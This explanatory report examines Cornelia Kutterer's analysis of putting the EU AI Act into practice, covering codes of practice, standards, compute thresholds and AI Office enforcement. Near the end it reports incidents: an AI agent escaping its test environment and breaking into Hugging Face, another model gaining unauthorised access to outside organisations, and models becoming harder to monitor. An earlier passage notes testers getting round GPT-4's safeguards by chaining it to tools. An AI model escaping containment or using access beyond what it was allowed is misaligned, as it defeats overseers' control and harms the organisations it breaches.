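# Cornelia Kutterer on putting the EU AI Act into practice

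## Who is Cornelia Kutterer, and what does putting the AI Act into practice involve?

Cornelia Kutterer is a German technology lawyer and a senior research fellow at the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence (MIAI) in Grenoble. She writes about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act puts duties on companies that build, sell or use AI, but many of these are worded so broadly that a company cannot tell from the text alone what it has to do. Putting the Act into practice therefore involves writing the detail and checking that companies follow it, and Kutterer's work on the Act is mostly about this stage.

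### Career and affiliations

Kutterer spent most of her working life in Brussels policy jobs before she took up research. Her CV, on UC Law SF's *Cornelia Kutterer* page, starts with the European Parliament and a US law firm. From June 2004 to August 2008 she headed the legal department of BEUC, the European consumer organisation. She then moved to Microsoft, where she worked until August 2023, at first representing the company on consumer, privacy and security policy. From March 2017 she ran a ten-person team on competition and regulation and led Microsoft's European policy work on AI and privacy. She was therefore working on AI policy for a company that the AI Act would regulate while the EU institutions drafted and negotiated it.

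She joined MIAI in June 2023, two months before she left Microsoft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Cornelia Kutterer* page describes the post as part-time. In December 2023 she became managing director of the Belgian branch of Considerati, a consultancy that sells legal, AI governance and policy advice. That month she also became senior adviser to SaferAI, a French non-profit that researches AI safety. In 2024 she began teaching AI governance at UC Law San Francisco.

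Some of these posts have changed since. Her faculty profile at UC Law SF now lists her as an adviser to Considerati and chief legal officer of an unnamed start-up. Lexxion's *Cornelia Kutterer, LL.M*, an undated biography that is apparently her most recent, identifies the start-up as Scrydon, which she co-founded. It also lists part-time roles at UC Law San Francisco, MIAI and SaferAI, where she is now a senior policy fellow. Scrydon sells software that businesses use to run AI agents. Its *We make your organisation's processes Agentic* advertises the software as "sovereign" and compliant.

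These interests conflict. A consultancy earns money from complicated rules, a start-up usually wants simple ones, and a safety non-profit wants strict ones. The OECD, whose expert group on AI risk she belongs to, classes her as "Business" on its *Cornelia Kutterer* page, directly under her university title. Her MIAI papers carry a notice that the views are the author's alone. In the first of them, five months after leaving Microsoft, she defended new duties for the developers of large models, arguing that everyone who builds on those models would benefit. It is hard to read that as advocacy for her old employer. Her preference for codes that developers help to write, rather than formal standards, is more consistent with an industry background.

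### Publications

Her published research on AI regulation is small:

- 12 January 2024: Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, on the rules for large models.
- 27 February 2024: *What if you move on from your AI companion?*, on whether EU data portability rights would let people switch from one AI agent to another and take their data along.
- May 2024: an overview of AI agents in a set of articles on portability from the Data Transfer Initiative, as the Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) records.
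- 7 March 2025: Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, on the code of practice for large models, written with her MIAI colleague Theodoros Karathanasis.

Her 2024 CV also lists a forthcoming piece on platform regulation, *Regulating the Digital Giants*.

Kutterer's January 2024 paper, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, predates the final text of the Act. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, but nobody had published the text. Kutterer worked from a compromise proposal that the Spanish presidency of the Council had circulated the day before the deal and that the news service Contexte had leaked. She called the paper a "beta version" and promised to adapt it once the text was final. The main structure she described survived into the law, but some article numbers and smaller details changed, so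 the paper is not a reliable source for what the Act now requires.

### Risk categories and the two tiers for models

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels. The top level covers practices that the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and building face databases by scraping the internet. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. A later amendment added a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, with effect from December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, including exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications, which may go on sale only if they meet detailed requirements. The third level, limited risk, mainly carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other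 systems are classed as minimal risk and carry no specific duties. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that high-risk uses would make up 5% to 15% of AI applications.

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single use by which to classify it. It can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Kutterer, who also uses the term "foundation model", traces how lawmakers came to address these models. Under the 2021 proposal, suppliers of pre-trained models were expected only to cooperate with the companies that used them. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and still tied the duties to high-risk uses. The Parliament took longer, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT, and its June 2023 position put duties on the models themselves.

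The final compromise gave GPAI models their own chapter with two tiers of rules. Every provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, but not the copyright ones. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than a set amount of compute. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

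Critics said that imposing duties on models regardless of their use broke with the idea of regulating by risk. Kutterer argued that systemic risks do not belong to any one application, so the upper tier widens the law's scope without changing its logic. She compared the design to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, which has basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the very large. Her argument works better for the upper tier than for the lower one, where the paperwork is the same for a harmless model as for a worrying one. For the lower tier, she answered that model suppliers were already expected to share information under the 2021 proposal, and that the new chapter only made this a general rule.

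### Standards, codes and guidelines

The Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. It doesn't specify what error rate is appropriate in, for example, software that ranks job applicants, and a number fixed in 2024 would have become outdated. The lawmakers left such questions to three kinds of document, which differ widely in legal force.

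A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, does this work. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to prove in another way that it complies. Kutterer and Karathanasis point out that the Commission's request of May 2023 did not include GPAI models, so the standards now in preparation concern high-risk AI systems.

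For the models, the Act instead provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document that model providers, independent experts, national authorities and civil society groups draw up with the help of the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office published the GPAI code on 10 July 2025. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, called it the first major effort in the world to turn broad AI safety principles into enforceable measures, although the Commission can enforce the Act, not the code. Under Article 53(4) (numbered 52.4 in Kutterer and Karathanasis), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

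Lawyers differ on how much protection signing the code gives. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) says that providers who sign the code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's GPAI duties. Kutterer and Karathanasis also wrote that signatories can use a code as a presumption of conformity if the AI Office finds it adequate. Taylor Wessing (2025) warned that the code is a straightforward way to show compliance but no "safe harbour". The Act's wording supports Taylor Wessing's reading, because Article 53(4) attaches the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards. A signatory can therefore use the code to show compliance, but the Commission can still find that it has not complied. Signing also matters if the Commission fines a provider, because it takes commitments under a code into account when setting the amount, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover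 or €15 million.

The Commission can also go beyond a voluntary code. It can approve the code by a legal act and give it "general validity" across the Union, though the AI Act does not define that term. It could also have written common rules of its own if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

Guidelines have the least legal force of the three documents. The Commission uses them to explain how it interprets the Act, and has issued them on the banned practices, the definition of an AI system and GPAI models. They do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. For GPAI models, they matter more than their legal status suggests, because the Commission also enforces the rules and a provider that departs from its interpretation can expect questions.

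### Who does what: the case of a recruitment tool

Suppose a software firm sells an employer a tool that ranks job applications, and the tool runs on another company's GPAI model. The Act applies to all three businesses, and more than one supervisor is involved.

The model's developer answers to the Commission, which has exclusive power over the GPAI chapter and acts through the AI Office. The developer must give the software firm enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the model is one of the most advanced, the developer also has the upper-tier duties. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office on which models belong in the upper tier and how to test them.

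The software firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system. Before it sells the tool, it must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, test for accuracy and make sure that a person can oversee the results. JTC 21's standards are meant to explain how to do this. The firm carries out the conformity check itself for a recruitment tool, but an outside certification body must do so for some other products, such as many medical devices. National authorities designate and supervise those bodies. They also police the market and can demand the firm's files or order the tool off sale. The employer has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, keep a competent person in charge and inform the people the tool assesses.

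Suppose the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The national authority can investigate the tool, but the cause may lie in how the developer trained the model. The AI Office supervises the model, so the two bodies have to work together. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, helps coordinate national authorities, advises the Commission and helps monitor codes of practice. An advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics contributes technical expertise.

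If the software firm had used a narrow model, trained only to sort CVs, the GPAI chapter would not apply, and the firm would have to secure the information it needs by contract with the supplier. Kutterer found the reasoning behind this difference unclear, since biased data can affect narrow models too, and she thought lawmakers had missed a chance to make that part of the market more transparent. The recruitment case supports her view, because a biased model can harm an applicant just as much when it is narrow.

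### The original calendar

Lawmakers staggered the start of these duties. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, most provisions that did not apply immediately were to start applying six to 36 months after the Act entered into force. Verfassungsblog (2025) gives two dates for GPAI models, one for new models and one for those already on the market.

| Date | What was due under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
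|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 May 2025 | Codes of practice ready |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models; member states designate their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment; Commission can fine GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products; duties for GPAI models on the market before August 2025 |

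The plan depended on the detailed documents being published before the duties they explain took effect. The GPAI code came ten weeks late and left providers of new models 23 days to study it. The standards for high-risk AI systems were further behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) could cite only working drafts from January 2026, seven months before the makers of recruitment tools were due to comply. According to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus takeaways for financial services*, the Commission had by then proposed moving that date to 2 December 2027 in its Digital Omnibus on AI.

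## Should model providers follow a code of practice or a formal standard?

Kutterer thought a code of practice was better for managing the risks of GPAI models, but that formal standards might be better for measuring what the models can do. Events since 2024 support her on speed. Experts drafted the GPAI code in a little over nine months, while the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three years. There is much less evidence on whether a standard would be a poor fit for GPAI models, because the Commission has not asked for one.

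### Kutterer's case for codes

Kutterer starts with the codes the Commission had promoted over the previous decade on hate speech, intellectual property, child safety and disinformation, often where member states did not want a common law or where new technology needed a response. These codes serve different legal purposes. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company can use a code to demonstrate that it complies. Under the DSA, very large platforms use codes to reduce risks, and the Commission can enforce the underlying duties. The GPAI code, like those under the GDPR, is a way to demonstrate compliance, but she noted that signatories can also use it to make commitments that go beyond the law.

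Kutterer most valued a code's flexibility, because signatories can revise it as models and safety research advance, without waiting for lawmakers to amend the Act. She thought the code's drafters could fill several gaps she had found in the December 2023 compromise, including uncertainty about which risks are specific to advanced models and which benchmarks to trust. She also expected a wide range of participants to produce more complete rules than companies would write alone.

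Kutterer acknowledged that a code works only if providers are willing to cooperate. Signatories report on their own conduct and must first agree on a common way of reporting, which could cause delays. Somebody also has to choose a balanced set of participants. She judged that the benefits offset these risks, and pointed to the EU's code on disinformation as useful experience. That precedent is less encouraging than she suggested, since Twitter had withdrawn from that code in May 2023.

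Formal standards, in her view, offer clarity and consistency. She had three objections to using them for GPAI models:

- CEN and CENELEC work by consensus, which may be too slow for AI.
- A standard could impose a "one-size-fits-all approach" on models with very different uses.
- Too few outside groups might take part.

For the last point, she cited a 2021 legal analysis of the draft Act by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. She gave no figures or examples for the other two, so in January 2024 they were predictions.

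Kutterer was most puzzled by the plan to let providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appeared. Companies and civil society groups would put a lot of work into the code, and standards bodies might then replace it. But a code can serve as a trial run, and the effort isn't wasted if the standard's drafters reuse what worked. Kutterer herself wrote that a code can make developing standards more efficient. A provider worried about legal challenges might also want a standard solely for its presumption of conformity, even if the standard's text were identical to the code's.

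She suggested using codes and standards for different tasks. She proposed codes for risk mitigation, with joint commitments and performance indicators for each signatory, because the right way to reduce a risk depends on the model and its setting. Standards might be more appropriate for benchmarking capabilities. This makes sense because test results are hard to compare if every developer measures differently. But the same paper describes AI benchmarks as new, disputed and quickly multiplying, and the slow consensus process behind standards is badly suited to them. A standard for how to run and report tests would probably last longer than one that specified which tests to use.

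Kutterer also wanted the code to cover how developers release models. They can keep a model private, offer it through an online interface, widen access in stages or publish everything. Many releases described as "open" are only partly open. She thought the negotiators had missed a chance to consider these degrees of openness, and suggested that the code could explore the reasons for release decisions and who is responsible for them.

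### The GPAI code, from drafting to signature

The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text in four working groups. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and rightsholders' groups could comment on three drafts. The chairs did not need everyone's agreement, which largely explains why they finished within a year. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while other participants had less access. Kutterer had warned that the balance of stakeholders would be crucial, and neither a code nor a standard guarantees it.

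The final code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Providers fill in a form that describes the model, its training and its energy use. They keep it up to date and give the relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office on request.
- **Copyright.** Providers adopt a copyright policy, respect machine-readable requests not to collect a website's content, take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and accept complaints from rightsholders.
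- **Safety and security.** This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers write a framework for managing the risks, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office before release. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

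The safety chapter is close to what Kutterer had in mind for risk mitigation. All signatories follow the same process, but each defines its own levels of acceptable risk in its framework. The chapter lacks the individual performance indicators she expected, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare signatories' performance. It partly meets her wish on release decisions by listing staged access among the possible safety measures. A provider can start with vetted users, widen access as it learns from monitoring, or hold back the downloadable version at first. However, the chapter gives no general rule for when a developer should choose one form of release over another.

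Flexible wording has also made the code somewhat less clear, and Kutterer conceded that clarity is an advantage of standards. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret this commitment. This legal analysis includes a detailed checklist and focuses on the measure about the four responsibilities because it needs the most clarification. Until then, companies that signed in 2025 had to interpret the commitment themselves.

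The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. No Chinese developer was on the list. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but the gaps show the dependence on willing providers that Kutterer had described. Refusing to sign does not exempt a provider from the Act. As Kutterer had noted, a provider of a model with systemic risk that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission another way of complying.

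By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The move to replace the code with a standard, which Kutterer questioned, has therefore not begun. Developers still have the code she preferred, but without the legal certainty that a standard would add.

### Why JTC 21's standards are late

JTC 21's work on high-risk AI systems is the closest available test of Kutterer's doubts about formal standards. The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies and draft the texts in working groups. A finished draft goes to the Enquiry, a public stage where national bodies and other interested parties can comment. A Formal Vote normally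 follows. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, but JTC 21 missed that too.

Consensus was only part of the problem. JTC 21 began work more than a year before the Act was final, so its experts were at first writing detail for a text that could still change. They could not simply adopt existing international standards either. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and rejected it as a basis for the Act's rules on quality management because it uses a different concept of risk and has different aims. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed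 all the drafts. According to the Commission, they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures they called exceptional and temporary, aimed at making the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. If the Enquiry result was positive, a draft could skip the Formal Vote, and any comments from the Enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. The two bodies defend this as a balance between speed and inclusiveness in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

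These measures support Kutterer's argument better than the missed deadlines do. To save time, the standards bodies cut back on collective drafting and voting, the parts of the process that produce consensus. Their process also became more like the one used for the GPAI code, in which a few people drafted and many commented.

A year later, on 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited the first of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for providers of AI systems, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The others were still in development that month. The new standard helps a company organise its compliance work, but the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants still had no harmonised standard on how accurate the tool must be. Lawmakers gave the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

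| | GPAI code | First high-risk standard |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | September 2024 | Request in May 2023 |
| Final text | July 2025 | October 2026 |
| Who decided the wording | Independent chairs | Experts and national standards bodies |
| Effect | Signatories can use it to show compliance | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

The gap is large even if the count for the standard starts in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, at 26 months against a little over nine. Part of it reflects the standard's stronger legal effect, which gives the Commission good reason to insist on precise wording. High-risk standards also have to work for everything from recruitment software to medical devices, whereas a GPAI standard would concern far fewer companies. That might make a GPAI standard quicker to agree, or it might take longer because researchers still disagree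 about how to test the most capable models. JTC 21's delay therefore supports Kutterer's prediction that formal standards would be slow, but it doesn't show whether a single standard would fit GPAI models badly, as she also claims.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Her third objection, narrow participation, became the subject of a formal complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In the complaint, made on 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory criticised how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for.

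The complaint relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

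In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It argued that drafts and minutes therefore fall outside the 2024 judgment, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it did not have the information. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else took part, or their affiliations, without consent.

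On industry dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the Commission says it has no official statistics. The "independent" category may also include consultants working for industry, since one of the complaints is that consultants do not have to name their clients. And a head count does not measure influence, since a large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting while a charity may have one person covering several committees.

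Other parts of the reply are more persuasive. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting, and all four follow JTC 21's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafted the quality management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, though the environmental body ECOS mostly monitors the work. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. The Commission also defended a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

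JTC 21 is not an industry-only committee, but Kutterer's concern about limited engagement was reasonable. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system to make it faster and to give smaller companies more representation.

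The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted much of the Commission's account of its monitoring but did not consider the matter closed. In her letter of 30 April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

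In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways to make the bodies more transparent, and the headline of her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) puts that request first. The finding applies to the Commission and not to JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit.

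## Can the AI Office and national authorities supervise what the Act covers?

A code or a standard has little effect unless the AI Office and national authorities check that companies follow it. Kutterer's 2024 paper is mainly about GPAI models, which the AI Office supervises. She doubted that the law gave a clear way to identify which models need close supervision, and warned that supervising them would take substantial resources. The AI Office has since gained strong legal powers, but all its publicly reported actions up to early December 2026 were requests for information. Many member states were late in setting up any authority.

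### The compute threshold

The Act puts a GPAI model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". These are hard to measure, so the law uses training compute as a stand-in and presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. According to Kutterer, compute entered the negotiations late, and the proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^26.

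The threshold counts all the operations in the training run. One of Kutterer's footnotes instead defines FLOPs as operations per second, which measures how fast a computer works. Her main text does describe a way to calculate the total, by multiplying the computers' speed by the number of seconds they ran. But the mix-up weakens her argument that FLOPs will become a less precise measure as hardware improves. A faster chip finishes a training run sooner without changing the number of operations. Better hardware mainly lowers the cost of training runs that cross the threshold, so more developers will cross it.

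A common estimate of the total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and four more to work out how to adjust the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Against the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
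| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |

Kutterer expected the threshold to "decay over time" because developers were learning to get more capability out of less compute. Researchers had found that existing large language models had been trained on too little data for their size. Meta's LLaMA models had shown that a smaller model with more and better data could beat a larger one. If that continued, models below the threshold would become as capable as those lawmakers had meant to catch. The argument is sound, although the middle row of the table shows that a smaller model does not always need less compute, because training on extra data uses compute too. The threshold decays when better data and methods produce more capability from the same number of operations.

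The Commission accepts part of this. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from March 2025, acknowledges that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or their scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The Commission can designate such a model individually after looking at test results, user numbers and access to tools. It can also change the threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law. The Act therefore has a remedy for the decay Kutterer predicted, but the remedy depends on the AI Office noticing which models have become dangerous.

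### Benchmarks and circular definitions

The AI Office needs good tests to notice this, and Kutterer thought the available ones were weak. Her main example was HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. It had run into high costs and limited access to data. Language also depends on context, so a score from one setting may not apply in another. She added that researchers knew little about how competition for high scores affects the results, citing a study co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He now chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office on these questions.

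Kutterer's most serious criticism was that the Act's definitions are circular. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has those capabilities. None of the definitions specifies what a model must be able to do before it is dangerous, so the most advanced models would qualify even if every leading model were harmless.

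The words "specific to" cause another problem. Kutterer went through the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and found that most had already appeared in smaller models. The new risk was interaction with other systems, since testers chained GPT-4 to other tools and got around its safeguards. A strict reading of the definition could exclude disinformation or bias, however widespread the harm, because smaller models cause them too. She asked why a known risk should not count once it becomes systemic.

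Kutterer looked to the DSA for a way to measure systemic risk. A study of Russian disinformation for the Commission had combined the severity of content with the size of its audience, so that very harmful content needed fewer viewers to count as a systemic risk. She thought the Commission might reason similarly about models, but noted that a model's output, unlike a post on a platform, is not directly public.

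The code of practice has since named four risks, which gives providers a practical list, but the legal definition is still circular.

### The right to rebut

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Kutterer compared this with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, under which Apple and Microsoft had contested the Commission's plans to regulate iMessage, Bing and other services. Under the DSA, a platform can only make such a challenge in court. She suggested that lawmakers gave providers this right because so little was known about systemic risks, and predicted that providers would use it because the definitions were vague.

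This prediction is difficult to check. Providers send notifications and supporting arguments through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission describes as confidential, so a rebuttal would not necessarily become public. Indirect evidence suggests that the leading developers have mostly accepted the upper tier. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reported that most of the relevant providers had signed and were implementing the code of practice. Even xAI signed the code's chapter on systemic risk. A developer that advertises its model as the best in the world would also struggle to argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

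### What the July 2025 guidelines settled

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider of a GPAI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines also help companies determine whether they qualify for an exemption and what to expect from enforcement. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* notes. This is the compute threshold for the GPAI chapter, and the law presumes systemic risk only at a hundred times as much compute.

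The guidelines also give a rule of thumb for when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one, a question the Commission had called difficult in March 2025. This happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Most companies that adapt a model to their own needs use far less, so they stay outside the GPAI chapter. The guidelines also count the operations used to generate artificial training data as part of a model's compute, which removes some of the uncertainty Kutterer had found in the calculation.

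The guidelines did not resolve Kutterer's larger questions. They cannot change the 10^25 threshold or the definition of systemic risk. They explain how to count compute but do not establish how much capability or danger a given amount implies.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission could not enforce the GPAI rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its powers now increase in severity, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

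- **Information (Article 91).** The AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including the source code.
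- **Measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can also impose the fines described earlier. The AI Office may open a formal dialogue with the provider before it demands access or measures. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

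Kutterer had also complained that rules on access to advanced models for risk evaluation were "noticeably lacking", and she wanted qualified researchers to be able to test closed models. Article 92 partly addresses this by giving the regulator and its chosen experts a right of access, but other researchers still need the developer's permission.

Her warning about resources was one sentence in the paper's abstract and gave no estimate of how many people the work would take. The figures published since then vary because they count different teams. In July 2026, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, where Kutterer is a fellow, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official told the same reporter that there were 145 staff in total, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team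 and 38 in the AI safety team. Touzet's figure is close to the size of either team alone, and together they have 72 people.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which would bring the two teams to about 110. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement, recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030, according to Christoph. He also pointed out that the Commission's DSA team had more staff and could draw on years of competition cases, while few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

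Officials have answered the criticism in two ways. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission also says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Dialogue is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it works only if companies are open. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers had been reluctant to share information, including the training data summary that the Act requires.

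### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name them. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

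This was a broad start for a small office that had roughly two enforcement staff for each company. It also resembles the routine check that Christoph recommended in May, when he argued that early requests would reveal gaps before those gaps became accepted practice.

A harder case had already arisen in July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One of Anthropic's models separately gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Kutterer's paper does not discuss such a case, but the incidents fit the one risk she identified as new in GPT-4, its interaction with other systems.

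The Commission responded publicly on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. The AI Office then decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission was still gathering facts. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

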